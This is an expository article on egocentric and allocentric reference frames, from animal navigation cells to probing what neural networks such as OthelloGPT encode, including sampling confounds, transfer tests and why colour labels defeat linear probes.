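# Egocentric and Allocentric Reference Frames in What Neural Networks Learn About Their Environments

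## What a reference frame is, and what it means for a network to use one

A reference frame is an origin and a set of axes used to state positions or identities. Suppose a lamp stands two metres to the left of someone in a room and one metre from the room's north wall. If the person turns round, the lamp is now on their right but still one metre from the north wall. "Two metres to my left" is an egocentric description because its origin is the acting agent and its forward axis is the agent's heading (the direction it faces). "One metre from the north wall" is allocentric, meaning that it is relative to the world, so it does not change when the agent turns.

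Neuroscientists use the distinction to classify brain cells whose firing depends on where an animal is or on what surrounds it. The distinction also applies to artificial neural networks that learn to play board games, navigate simulated mazes or answer questions about pictures. Usually nobody specifies which frame such a network should use to encode its surroundings. Training rewards good moves or good predictions, and either frame can support them, so experiments are needed to find out which one a given network uses. The results are easy to misread, partly because the words "egocentric" and "allocentric" conflate two separate choices.

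### Origin and axes

Klatzky (1998), in *Allocentric and Egocentric Spatial Representations*, remarked that the literature had generally not defined "egocentric" and "allocentric" well. Wolbers and Wiener (2014), in *Challenges for identifying the neural mechanisms that support spatial navigation*, still complained that different authors used the terms differently. Much of this confusion goes away if one asks separately where a frame's origin is and what fixes its axes, as Shusterman and Li do in *A framework for work on frames of reference*. The origin and the axes can each come from the agent or from the world, which gives four combinations.

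| | Axes from the agent's heading | Axes from the world |
|---|---|---|
| **Origin at the agent** | "The ball is three steps to my right." (heading-relative vector) | "The ball is three steps east of me." (world-aligned vector) |
| **Origin in the world** | "From where I stand, the ball is to the left of the cup." | "The ball is five steps east and three steps north of the room's south-west corner." (world position) |

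Everyone agrees that the heading-relative vector is egocentric and the world position is allocentric. The sentence about the cup, which is ordinary English, uses the cup as the origin and takes left and right from the speaker's body. Shusterman and Li count it as egocentric because they classify frames by their axes. *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (2024) points out that even when a viewer supplies the frame, there are several ways of carrying the viewer's axes over to the scene.

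"Three steps east of me" causes the most confusion. In *Neuronal vector coding in spatial cognition*, Bicanski and Burgess describe a grid of detectors around an animal, each responding to anything at a particular distance and direction. The grid always travels with the animal, but it rotates with the animal only if the directions are ahead, left and right, not if they are compass directions. Neuroscientists call the non-rotating grid allocentric. Levinson (1996), in *Frames of Reference and Molyneux's Question*, classifies any coordinate system with its origin in the subject's own body as egocentric, which would include the non-rotating grid. The two accounts agree on the facts here and differ only on whether the label should depend on the grid's origin or its orientation.

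The same confusion surrounds path integration, in which an animal tracks its position by adding up its own movements. A desert ant does this to get home across featureless ground. Hauser (2026), in *Thinking of Oneself as Someone*, classes the ant's running estimate of distance and bearing as egocentric, because the vector starts at the ant. *Navigating space and the developing mind* describes how other researchers increasingly treated path integration as allocentric, since models tie it to grid cells, which supply world coordinates. Hauser concedes that the boundary is "far from neat". A classic model of rodent navigation, for example, has a stage that measures distances from the animal but directions relative to the world. The safest name for such a representation is a world-aligned vector code, which is often all that "allocentric" means in neuroscience.

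World position is difficult to define because a place, unlike an agent, may have no natural origin or forward direction. Wolbers and Wiener give the example of someone walking around St Peter's Square in Rome, which is oval, so nothing obvious fixes the axes. The problem gets worse once the walker leaves by a curving side street. They argue that in most environments, allocentric distance is measured between objects because there is no natural zero point. A simulated maze has a zero point because its programmer chose one, but there is no particular reason for a network that learns the maze to use the same one.

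### Converting one into the other

A single formula connects the codes. If an agent and an object have world positions p_agent and p_object, the object's heading-relative position is

p_ego = R(−heading) (p_object − p_agent)

The bracket moves the origin to the agent. R then rotates the result so that "forward" lines up with the way the agent faces. The first coordinate runs east and the second north, and heading is measured anticlockwise from north, so north is 0° and east is −90°. R(a) rotates a vector anticlockwise through the angle a, taking (x, y) to (x cos a − y sin a, x sin a + y cos a). The two resulting numbers are steps to the agent's right and steps ahead.

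The agent is at (2, 3), facing north, and an object is at (5, 3). The subtraction gives (3, 0), which is three steps east. The heading is 0°, so the rotation changes nothing and the object is three steps to the agent's right. If the agent turns to face east, the subtraction still gives (3, 0), but R(90°) takes this to (0, 3), so the object is three steps straight ahead. If the agent then takes one step forward, to (3, 3), the subtraction gives (2, 0) and the same rotation gives (0, 2), so the object is two steps ahead.

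| Stage | Agent | World position of object | World-aligned vector | Heading-relative vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (2, 3), facing north | (5, 3) | 3 east, 0 north | 3 right, 0 ahead |
| After the turn | (2, 3), facing east | (5, 3) | 3 east, 0 north | 0 right, 3 ahead |
| After the step | (3, 3), facing east | (5, 3) | 2 east, 0 north | 0 right, 2 ahead |

Of the two vectors and the world position, turning changes only the heading-relative vector, while stepping changes both vectors but not the world position. The cup sentence changes with a turn but not with a step, the opposite of the world-aligned vector. If the object at (5, 3) is a cup and a ball lies at (5, 5), the ball is two steps beyond the cup at the start and two steps to the cup's left after the turn, and it is still to the left after the step. Turns and steps together therefore distinguish all four codes, but neither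 does so alone. Distance cannot distinguish the two agent-centred vectors, since in both it is three at the start, three after the turn and two after the step. Wolbers and Wiener make a corresponding point about place cells, the hippocampal cells that fire when an animal is in one particular spot. These cells' firing depends on distance from landmarks, but that is not enough to establish which frame the distance belongs to.

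The subtraction in the formula is also easier for a neural network than the rotation, because subtraction is a weighted sum, the network's basic operation. Rotation multiplies the position by the sine and cosine of the heading, and no weighted sum with fixed weights can do that for every heading.

Agents also need to convert allocentric information into egocentric information, because they plan in terms of places but move relative to their own bodies. Bermudez-Contreras, Clark and Wilber (2020), in *The Neuroscience of Spatial Navigation and the Relationship to Artificial Intelligence*, describe a driver who must translate a location on a mental map into "turn left" at a particular junction. In a grid world with four headings, the rotation can be done with a lookup table. For an agent facing east, "go north" becomes "turn 90° anticlockwise", followed by "go forward".

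Turning a person around can show which reference frame they are using. In one task that Shusterman and Li describe, a participant sees a toy rabbit, dog and fish in a row, turns through 180° and rebuilds the row on another table. Speakers of languages that rely on left and right tend to keep the left-to-right order, and speakers of languages that rely on terms like "uphill" or "north" tend to keep the compass order. But experimenters could quickly get English speakers, who normally keep left and right, to switch by raising the blinds and letting them see outside. An agent can have both frames available, in which case a single test shows only which one it used on that occasion.

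### From "left" and "right" to "mine" and "yours"

Board games can also be described egocentrically or allocentrically, even though the players have no physical heading. In Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs on a 64-square board and flipping each other's discs. An allocentric, or colour-fixed, encoding labels each disc black or white regardless of whose turn it is. An egocentric, or player-relative, encoding labels each disc "mine" or "yours" from the standpoint of the side to move. The side to move is analogous to heading, and "mine" and "yours" are analogous to left and right.

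The algebra is simpler here than in space, because multiplication by +1 or −1 replaces the rotation. Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The player-relative value is t × c, where +1 means "mine" and −1 means "yours". A black disc in a corner, which neither player can ever flip, has the value +1 when Black is to move. One move later, when it is White's turn, its value is −1, though the disc hasn't changed. A square keeps its name in both encodings, so nothing corresponds to moving the origin, and the analogy covers only the axes.

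Hauser argues that the distinction applies beyond space, to temporal, bodily and cognitive properties, and his reasoning also applies to games. An egocentric representation contains no symbol for the agent, so "the tree is to the left" does not specify whose left. An allocentric map can include the agent as one item among others, but it cannot guide action until it does. For example, when experimenters released fruit bats in an unfamiliar crater, the bats flew about at random until they had cleared the cliffs, and only then set off for home. A colour-fixed Othello board likewise does not determine the legal moves until one adds whose turn it is, whereas a player-relative board needs no such addition, because the same pattern of "mine" and "yours" permits the same moves for either colour.

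### What each frame makes easy

Egocentric and allocentric frames can represent the same facts, but the frame a network learns determines which situations count as alike, and therefore what carries over to a new situation.

World coordinates are better suited to long-term memory. Wolbers and Wiener note that an agent with a purely egocentric memory would have to update its vector to every possible goal each time it moved, whereas an agent with a map need only update its own position. Egocentric coordinates can be better for local skills, because a rule such as "turn left when the wall ahead is close" works at any wall in any room.

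Shani and Dayan (2026) measured this second effect in *Composing egocentric and allocentric maps for flexible navigation*. Their simulated agent searched for a reward on a 20-by-20 grid scattered with U-shaped barriers, and the barriers and reward moved every 1,000 episodes. The agent learned successor representations, which are predictions of how often it would soon find itself in each possible state. It had one set for positions in the world and another for the view in front of it, and it added the values that the two sets gave each action. A comparison agent had only the world-position set. Over 30 series of worlds, the agent with both sets quickly found efficient routes again after each change, while the comparison agent got caught in new barriers and avoided empty areas where barriers used to be.

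The designers supplied both frames and built the worlds to share local structure, so the experiment shows what an egocentric frame is good for but not whether a network would learn one unprompted. The benefit shrank when the worlds had less local structure in common. An agent that learned directly from the egocentric view, without the predictions, hardly did better than the one with no egocentric component, so the frame was not sufficient by itself. Shani and Dayan also recall earlier work in which descriptions such as "the object in my left hand" made learning worse, because the right action depended on a history that the description left out.

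Even the smaller change from world position to world-aligned vector can affect learning. Leikanger (2022), in *Navigating Conceptual Space*, trained agents to catch green objects and avoid red ones. An agent with world positions reached about 0.29 points per second after more than 160 minutes, while one that also had the world-aligned vectors approached 0.55 after 15 minutes. The vectors came from subtracting positions, so they added no new information, but they doubled the number of states the agent could learn about, which may explain some of the gain.

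### Looking for a frame inside a network

A neural network consists of units, each of which computes a number, its activation, from the activations of the units that feed into it. A single unit sometimes tracks a quantity of interest, but more often a pattern of activations across many units does, which researchers call a population code. The grid of detectors around the animal is a population code. Each detector registers a wall at one distance and direction, and together they represent the layout of the room.

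A network uses a reference frame if its activations encode some variable in that frame and its later computations depend on those activations. Researchers can test the first condition with a linear probe. Without changing the network, they run it on many inputs, record its activations, and fit a weighted sum of the activations to predict a label, such as "black disc on this square". They can test the second condition by intervening on the activations. They change them, for instance until the probe's prediction flips from "mine" to "yours", and check whether the network's output changes as expected if the network uses that encoding.

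A probe can only find what its labels describe. Suppose a unit's value is +1 when the disc on some square is "mine", meaning it belongs to the player about to move, and −1 when it is "yours". A black disc then gives +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's, and a white disc does the reverse. If each side is to move equally often whatever the disc's colour, the unit's value carries no information about colour, and a linear probe with colour labels fails. Adding a second unit that tracks whose turn it is doesn't help, because colour is the product of the two values, and no weighted sum with a threshold classifies all four combinations correctly. With the labels "mine" and "yours", a linear probe on the first unit alone is perfect. Early work on an Othello-playing network ran into this problem.

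A linear probe can recover the world-aligned vector between agent and object even if the network never computes it. The vector is the difference between their world positions, so if linear probes can read both positions, one can also read the vector.

Rate maps carry a similar risk. A rate map plots the average activity of a cell or unit at each position. A place cell's map shows one bright patch, and a grid cell's shows a hexagonal pattern of patches. The researcher has to choose a frame for the positions. As Bicanski and Burgess explain, a cell that fires whenever a wall is straight ahead seems to respond to every wall when its activity is plotted on an ordinary map of the room. Shani and Dayan had this problem when they plotted their agent's predictions for facing a barrier, following a wall and facing a corner. The three were hard to tell apart on maps of the world but plainly different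 in egocentric coordinates.

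## Tests that tell egocentric from allocentric coding

If an animal keeps its head still, no recording can show which frame its brain cells use. When its nose points north, "30° to the right" and "30° east of north" are the same direction, so an egocentric cell and an allocentric cell respond identically. *Egocentric and allocentric representations in auditory cortex* (Town, Brimijoin and Bizley, 2017) showed this with simulated neurons tuned to the direction of a sound. With the head fixed at the centre of a ring of loudspeakers, an egocentric and an allocentric neuron had identical tuning curves (plots of firing rate against direction). When the simulated head turned, the egocentric neuron's curve turned with it, while the allocentric neuron's curve stayed fixed relative to the room. A test of reference frames needs a situation like this, where the two kinds of neuron would respond differently.

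### Drawing the map twice

The simplest test plots the same activity in both frames. Hinman, Chapman and Hasselmo (2019), in *Neuronal representation of environmental boundaries in egocentric coordinates*, did this for rats foraging in a square box. For the allocentric map, an ordinary rate map, they divided the floor into 3 cm squares, counted a cell's spikes (its electrical pulses) in each square, and divided by the time the rat spent there. For the egocentric map, they kept the rat at the centre and divided its surroundings into bins 3° wide and 2.5 cm deep. They then counted the spikes that occurred while a wall was in each bin and divided by the time a wall spent there.

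An egocentric boundary cell, which fires when a wall lies at a set distance and bearing relative to the animal's heading, should produce one bright patch on the egocentric map and a band around the edge of the box on the ordinary map. A place cell should produce a compact patch on the ordinary map and a weaker, more diffuse pattern on the egocentric one.

The egocentric map depends on which direction is defined as forward. When Hinman and colleagues used the rat's direction of movement, 171 of their 939 cells qualified as egocentric boundary cells. When they used head direction instead, only 17 cells qualified, 7 of which were among the 171. Two laboratories could therefore disagree about how common egocentric cells are only because they chose different axes.

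To test whether a pattern on a cell's egocentric map was stronger than chance, Hinman and colleagues shifted the cell's spikes in time by at least 30 seconds relative to the rat's movements, and repeated this 100 times. They counted the cell as an egocentric boundary cell only if its pattern was stronger than the 99th percentile of the shifted data. The test guards against noise, but it doesn't rule out allocentric coding. Shifting the spikes breaks their link with position as well as bearing, so a cell tuned to position can also pass the test.

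### The sampling confound

Animals don't visit every combination of position and heading equally often. Burgess, Cacucci and colleagues (2005), in *Characterizing multiple independent behavioral correlates of cell firing in freely moving animals*, described this uneven sampling as an obstacle to working out what a cell responds to. *Boundary coding in the rat subiculum* adds that the problem is often worst at the edges of an enclosure, which an animal can approach only from certain directions. Uneven sampling can even make a head direction cell, which fires when the head points in one compass direction, look like a place cell. Peyrache, Schieferstein and Buzsáki (2017), in *Transformation of the head-direction signal into a spatial code*, show a head direction cell that seems to fire more along the walls parallel to its preferred direction, because that is where the animal most often faces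 that way.

Suppose a rat runs in two strips of a box, one along the north wall and one along the south wall. Food usually arrives at the east end, so the rat faces east 80% of the time. A place cell fires 10 spikes per second anywhere in the north strip and 2 per second anywhere in the south strip, whichever way the rat is facing.

| Strip | Heading | Side on which the nearest wall lies | Time | Spikes |
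|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | East | Left | 80 s | 800 |
| North | West | Right | 20 s | 200 |
| South | East | Right | 80 s | 160 |
| South | West | Left | 20 s | 40 |

With the wall on the left, the cell fires 840 spikes in 100 seconds, or 8.4 per second. With the wall on the right, it fires 360 in 100 seconds, or 3.6 per second. The wall's bearing has no effect on the cell's firing, but an experimenter who plotted firing rate against bearing alone would conclude that the cell strongly prefers walls on the left.

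Which false tuning appears depends on how the rat usually moves. If it ran in circles instead, mostly east in the north strip and mostly west in the south strip, the false preference for left would vanish. The cell would appear to fire 8.4 times per second when the rat faces east and 3.6 times when it faces west, like a head direction cell.

One remedy is to balance the sampling across combinations of strip and bearing. If the experimenter keeps 20 seconds from each row of the table, both bearings give 240 spikes in 40 seconds, or 6 per second, and the false tuning disappears. *Cortical dissociation of spatial reference frames during place navigation* describes resampling data so that each of 64 squares of floor contributed equal time, which corrected for the animals' tendency to linger near a goal. Equalising time by place would not remove the false tuning in the example above, because the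 rat already spent 100 seconds in each strip.

The other remedy is a joint model, a statistical model that contains the rival variables together. For the example it could be

rate = exp(a + b_strip + b_bearing)

where a sets the overall rate and the other two terms raise or lower it. Within each strip the rate is the same on both bearings, so the best fit sets b_bearing to zero and assigns the whole fivefold difference to the strip.

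Such models are usually compared on held-out data, meaning parts of the recording not used for fitting. Held-out data alone don't solve the problem, because the rat's habits are the same there. If the firing rates also stay the same, a model with only bearing predicts the example's spikes better than the cell's average rate does, by about 0.12 bits per spike, so the false tuning passes the test. Comparing rival models exposes the confound, because a model with only the strip gains 0.35 bits per spike, and adding bearing to it gains nothing further.

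LaChance and Hasselmo (2024), in *Distinct codes for environment structure and symmetry in postrhinal and retrosplenial cortices*, used this approach on rats. Their model could include head direction, the egocentric bearing of the box's centre, the distance to the centre, and running speed. They divided each recording into ten parts and tested the model on each part after fitting it to the other nine. They added a variable only if it significantly improved the predictions. The model had no variable for position, so it might attribute the firing of a cell tuned only to place to one of the other variables.

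A joint model also has difficulty separating the effects of closely correlated variables. In *Subicular neurons encode concave and convex geometries* (2024), the egocentric bearing of a corner had a circular correlation of 0.43 with the bearing of a wall and −0.73 with the bearing of the centre. The researchers therefore fitted separate models for corners, walls and the centre to the same data. They treated a neuron as a candidate corner cell only if the corner model fitted it better than the alternatives.

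A third approach is to simulate the confound and correct for it. Peyrache and colleagues generated artificial spikes that depended only on an animal's recorded head movements and a cell's head direction tuning. Any spatial information in those spikes had to be spurious, so they subtracted it from the cell's score. Town and colleagues similarly used simulations to study ferrets, which tended to face the front of the arena. They simulated neurons using each ferret's real movements to measure how much tuning in one frame creates apparent tuning in the other, then tested whether real cells exceeded that amount. By a lenient criterion, 14 of 92 cells were tuned in both frames, but none were after correcting for the number of tests.

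### Changing the surroundings

No analysis can separate the two codes if some combinations of position and heading never occur. If the rat in the example always faced east, it would have a wall on its left exactly when it was in the north strip. The experimenter then has to change the animal's surroundings.

The table below gives predictions for six pure codes. A boundary vector cell fires when a wall lies at a set distance and compass direction, and an object-vector cell fires when an object does. A cell's "field" is the area of floor where it fires. The predictions assume a square box in which a card on one wall is the animal's only cue to direction.

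| Code | Animal turns on the spot | Card moves 90° to the next wall | Object moves 30 cm east | Box becomes larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World position (place cell) | No change | Field rotates 90° about the box's centre | No change | Field stays or stretches, depending on what fixes the coordinates |
| Head direction | Firing changes | Preferred direction rotates 90° | No change | No change |
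| World-aligned vector to a wall (boundary vector cell) | No change | Field moves to the next wall | No change | Field keeps its distance from the wall |
| Heading-relative vector to a wall (egocentric boundary cell) | Firing changes | No change | No change | Preferred bearing and distance stay the same |
| World-aligned vector to an object (object-vector cell) | No change | Field rotates 90° about the object | Field moves 30 cm east | No change |
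| Heading-relative vector to an object | Firing changes | No change | Preferred bearing and distance stay the same | No change |

Enlarging the box distinguishes the egocentric and allocentric wall codes from a code that measures distance as a fraction of the box's width. It can't distinguish the two wall codes from each other, because both keep a fixed distance from the wall. Rotating the card distinguishes them, but only if the animal takes its sense of direction from the card. If a field doesn't rotate with the card, the cell may be egocentric, or it may be allocentric and anchored to something the experimenter didn't move.

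For this reason it matters what else the animal can see. LaChance and Hasselmo surrounded their box with a black curtain and left a single white card as the visual landmark. Hinman and colleagues left the testing room visible and rotated the box by 45° relative to the room. Egocentric boundary cells kept their preferred distance and bearing from the walls, while the few head direction cells in the sample stayed aligned with the room.

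Duplicating a landmark can produce a clearer contrast than moving it. LaChance and Hasselmo placed a second, identical card on the wall opposite the first. A head direction cell anchored to a stable compass should keep one preferred direction, whereas a cell that depends on the egocentric bearing of a card should fire in two opposite directions. They saw both outcomes, in different brain regions.

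They also inserted walls to make the square box L-shaped, because the bearings of the centre and of nearby walls are hard to tell apart in a square but differ more in an L-shape. The rats' cells could also respond to the inserted walls because they were new, so two of the six rats were trained in the L-shape and then tested in the square, which was new to them. In one region, the extra firing near the inserted walls appeared only in the rats trained in the square, which suggests that some of it was a response to novelty.

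### Probes with rival labels

Researchers can run the same tests on the units of an artificial network, often more easily. In a simulator, they can place the agent in every combination of position and heading for equal time, which removes the sampling confound. The confound remains if they record only along routes the agent chooses.

When a code is spread over many units, researchers can train two linear probes on the same activations, one with allocentric labels and one with egocentric labels, in place of drawing two rate maps. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, compared probes for "black", "white" and "empty" with probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" in a network trained on Othello. They also trained a probe on a network with random weights and scored a baseline that always guessed the most common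 state of each square at each move.

Baselines are necessary because a probe trained on labels from the wrong reference frame can still score well. Suppose 40% of squares are empty, 30% hold black discs and 30% hold white ones. If the network's code is purely player-relative, a colour probe can identify the empty squares and get half of the discs right by guessing. It scores 70% without reading any disc's colour.

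Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes measuring every probe against a floor, which is what simple inputs already predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input could predict. The share of the gap that the probe recovers is

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Here the list of moves shows which squares are occupied, so the floor is 70% and the ceiling is 100%. A score of 85% would be halfway between them.

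### The transfer test

In a transfer test, the researcher trains a probe in one condition and tests it in another where egocentric and allocentric coding would produce opposite results. For a board game, this could mean training the probe on positions with Black to move and testing it on positions with White to move.

This example covers only occupied squares, with equal numbers of black and white discs. As before, c is a disc's colour and t is the side to move. In a player-relative network, activations follow t × c. The probe is trained with colour labels on Black's turns only, when t is +1 and the activation equals c, so it learns that a positive value means black. On White's turns, t is −1 and the activation equals −c, so the probe gets every disc's colour wrong and scores 0%. In a colour-fixed network, the activation equals c on every turn, so a probe trained the same way scores 100%.

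| Probe's labels | Training positions | Test positions | Player-relative code | Colour-fixed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black / white | Black to move | Black to move | 100% | 100% |
| Black / white | Black to move | White to move | 0% | 100% |
| Mine / yours | Black to move | White to move | 100% | 0% |
| Black / white | Both | Both | 50% | 100% |
| Mine / yours | Both | Both | 100% | 50% |

The score of 0% is more informative than the 50% that comes from mixing both sides. A probe can score 50% because the information is missing or because its labels don't match the code, but it can be wrong every time only if the activations encode the information with the sign reversed. If empty squares are also counted and make up 40% of the board, the predicted score rises from 0% to 40%, so researchers should report occupied squares separately.

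Nanda (2023), in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, ran this test by training separate probes on odd-numbered and even-numbered moves, and the result favoured the player-relative code. Splitting positions by move number only approximates splitting them by player, because an Othello player with no legal move must pass, after which odd-numbered moves may belong to White (Baldwin, 2024, *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*).

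For a navigating agent, the equivalent test is to train a probe at one heading and test it at others. Suppose a probe is trained to classify objects as east or west of an agent that always faces north. If the network's code is heading-relative, the probe learns to label objects on the agent's right as "east". When the agent faces south, its right is west, so the probe scores 0%. When the agent faces east, its right is south. If the objects are evenly spread, those to the south are equally likely to be east or west of the agent, so the probe scores 50%. If the code is world-aligned, the probe should score 100% at all three headings.

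Real scores fall between these extremes, and a lower score in the new condition doesn't necessarily mean the code has changed. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of simulated studies, then changed the balance of noise in the data. A probe's R², the share of variation it explained, fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the highest R² the data allowed had also fallen, and the probe now covered 82% of the achievable range, up from 78%. A transfer test needs the same check, which a researcher can make by training a fresh probe in the new condition and testing it there.

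### Editing the code

To test whether the Othello network used the information they had found with their probe, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg changed the activations that the probe associated with one square, turning one player's disc into the other's. They then took the network's top N moves, where N was the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them.

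That procedure shows that the network uses the edited directions, but changing one disc in one position is not enough to tell whether the frame is egocentric or allocentric. When Black is to move, changing a disc from "mine" to "yours" is the same as changing it from black to white, so both lead to the same legal moves.

A researcher can distinguish the two codes by learning an edit on one player's turns and applying it on the other's. In Othello, if three squares in a row are empty, black and white, White can play on the empty square because that traps the black disc between two white ones. On White's turn, the researcher adds the direction that makes the middle disc black on Black's turns. If the code is colour-fixed, the disc is already black, so the move stays legal. In a player-relative code, the direction represents "mine", which makes the disc white on White's turn, so White has nothing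 to trap and the move is no longer legal along that row.

Researchers can also distinguish the codes by editing the model's representation of whose turn it is, then checking both its moves and its internal board. If the edit comes early in the computation, the model should produce moves for the other side under either code, but "mine" and "yours" should swap across the internal board only if the code is player-relative. Baldwin made such an edit and saw the board change along with the moves, though the swap was imperfect.

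The same logic applies to a maze. If an edit learned while an agent faces north encodes "the goal is to the agent's left", applying it should make the agent turn left at any heading. If it encodes "the goal is to the west", applying it while the agent faces south should make the agent turn right.

### Tuning that moves part of the way

Some cells fit neither prediction exactly. When the head turns, their tuning moves relative to the room, but by less than the head does. A shift index measures this:

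shift index = change in preferred direction, measured in the room / change in head direction

Suppose a cell responds most strongly to sounds at 20° in the room, and the animal then turns its head by 40°. If the cell is egocentric, its preferred direction moves to 60°, giving an index of 40/40 = 1. If the cell is allocentric, its preferred direction stays at 20°, giving an index of 0. A cell whose preferred direction moves to 40° has an index of 0.5. Studies of eye movement can use the same ratio, dividing the shift in preferred direction relative to the head by the change in gaze. An index of 1 then means that the tuning moves with the eyes, and 0 means that it stays fixed to the head.

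A cell with an index of 0.5 might use a frame halfway between egocentric and allocentric, or it might add an egocentric input to an allocentric one. If both inputs have equally strong, cosine-shaped tuning, with peaks at 60° and 20° after the turn, their sum has a single peak halfway between them, at 40°. The index is also unreliable for small turns. A 10° error in the measured shift changes the index by 0.5 after a 20° turn, but by only 0.11 after a 90° turn.

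The index measures where tuning peaks, not how strong the tuning is. A gain field, in which tuning stays in one frame while another signal scales the response, therefore gets the same index as a response whose strength never changes.

Town and colleagues compared how well sound direction in each frame predicted a cell's responses, instead of relying on the peak. They subtracted one fit from the other to get a preference score, positive for egocentric cells and negative for allocentric ones. The scores formed two clusters, which is evidence for two groups of cells. A score near zero was ambiguous, since it could come from a mixed code or from an animal that hadn't turned its head enough to separate the frames.

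### Why finding one frame never rules out the other

If a probe can decode "mine" and "yours", that information is present in the network, but the network may also have a colour-fixed code. Different units, or different directions in the same units, can carry the two codes, and probes trained on both sides' turns can then score 100% with either set of labels. A transfer test can also give a misleading 50%, because a probe trained only on Black's turns may put equal weight on the two codes, which cancel out on White's turns.

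Averaging across cells can also hide a second code. When Town and colleagues averaged the responses of all their spatially tuned cells in each half of the brain, the tuning was consistent only relative to the head. But when they modeled each cell separately, a model based on direction in the room was better for 19 of 91 cells.

A failed linear probe is also weak evidence that the information is absent, as the earlier example of colour labels on a player-relative code showed. A more powerful probe can succeed even if the network never converts between frames, because the probe can do the conversion itself. Nanda suspects that an earlier nonlinear probe recovered disc colours from the Othello network this way, by reading "this disc is mine" and "I am playing white" separately and combining them. Any network that represents both facts contains enough information to work out every disc's colour,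 whether or not it does so.

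## Probing and editing the board inside Othello models

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network called OthelloGPT to predict legal Othello moves from lists of earlier moves. It is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with eight layers and about 25 million parameters. Its vocabulary is the names of the 60 squares open to play, since discs fill the four centre squares from the start. The lists don't mark which player made each move, and the network is never given the board or the rules. The version that most later studies examine was trained on 20 million games in which both players chose legal moves at random. In Garg's test on 1,000 new random games, it predicted a legal move in 99.94% of positions.

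A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, so the legal moves depend on the current board. Li and colleagues therefore looked for the board in OthelloGPT's activations, using probes that labelled each square black, white or empty. Linear probes mislabelled more than a fifth of the squares at every layer, while nonlinear probes, which were small networks with one hidden layer, mislabelled as few as 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that OthelloGPT tracks the board but encodes it nonlinearly.

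### The same network with different labels

Nanda and colleagues probed the same network with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty". The table shows the percentage of squares that each kind of probe classified correctly at successive depths.

| Depth | Linear, black/white/empty | Nonlinear, black/white/empty | Linear, mine/yours/empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
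| 2 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| 3 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| 5 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| 6 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| 7 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

Always guessing a square's most common state at that point in the game is 61.8% accurate. The linear colour probe's accuracy rises to about 75% and then stays there in deeper layers. With player-relative labels, a linear probe is more accurate than even the nonlinear colour probe at every layer.

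The top row probably mixes two points in the network. Before the first layer, the activations at each position contain only the latest move and its number in the list, and Nanda and colleagues' probe distinguished empty squares from occupied ones only 76.8% of the time. A probe can't get all three labels right more often than it gets "empty or occupied" right, so the 90.9% almost certainly comes from after the first layer. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained another eight-layer network and got 90.8% after its first layer, rising to 99.5%. Their linear colour probes scored between 74.9% and 75.8% at every layer, so the mismatch in the top row doesn't affect the conclusion.

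The result also holds for some variants of the game. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on variants of the rules, and linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" worked for each variant. The probes were less accurate in networks that had learned several variants at once.

### Why colour defeats a linear probe

As before, c is a disc's colour and t is the side to move, with Black as +1 and White as −1, so the player-relative value is m = t × c. Multiplying both sides by t gives c = t × m, because t × t is always 1. So a disc is black exactly when t and m have the same sign. This is a form of the exclusive-or problem, in which the answer depends on whether two inputs match and neither input alone helps predict it.

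Suppose a network encodes both t and m, and a linear probe calls a disc black whenever w₁t + w₂m + b is positive. To be right every time, it must satisfy four conditions:

- Black to move, disc is mine (black): w₁ + w₂ + b > 0
- White to move, disc is yours (black): −w₁ − w₂ + b > 0
- Black to move, disc is yours (white): w₁ − w₂ + b < 0
- White to move, disc is mine (white): −w₁ + w₂ + b < 0

Adding the first two gives b > 0, and adding the last two gives b < 0, so no choice of weights works.

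The probe can satisfy three of the four, but ordinary training doesn't find that solution. Training minimises the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows steeply when the probe is confidently wrong. If the four cases are equally common, their effects on the weights cancel out and the penalty is lowest at w₁ = w₂ = b = 0, where the probe does no better than chance.

This predicts a score of 73.4%. After n moves there are n + 4 discs on the board, which averages to 34 discs and 30 empty squares over positions from the first move to the 59th. Empty squares are easy to read because a square never becomes empty again after someone plays on it, and Nanda and colleagues' probe identified them with 98.9% accuracy after the first layer's attention. A probe that gets all 30 empty squares right and guesses the color of each of the 34 discs should get 30 + 17 = 47 of the 64 squares right.

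The observed 75% is slightly higher, and the flipping rule can account for the difference. The four cases aren't quite equally common, because the player who has just moved has more discs on average. Suppose that player leads by D discs. The opponent then places one disc and flips f, and so leads by 1 + 2f − D. The two leads add up to 1 + 2f, and every move flips at least one disc, so the average lead is at least 1.5. A linear probe that can read t can therefore do better by calling every disc the colour of whoever just moved. That raises the predicted score to at least 74.6%, or to 75.4% if moves flip two discs on average. Regularities on particular squares may also contribute.

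Garg's linear colour probe scored 74.5%, which is little evidence that it could read colour even partially. Garg computed the accuracy possible from knowing which player placed each disc, without working out any flips. This floor is 80%, and even a linear predictor with the same information gets 76%. With player-relative labels the floor was almost the same, at 81%, but the linear probe scored 98.6%, which is 92% of the way from the floor to a perfect score.

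The nonlinear probe succeeds with colour labels because, as Nanda suspected, it can compute whether t and m match. Two hidden units per square are enough. One outputs t + m − 1 and the other −t − m − 1, with negative values set to zero, as is standard in such networks. Their sum is 1 when t and m match and 0 when they don't. Li and colleagues' nonlinear result is therefore to be expected from a network that linearly encodes "mine" and the side to move.

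### Editing the board

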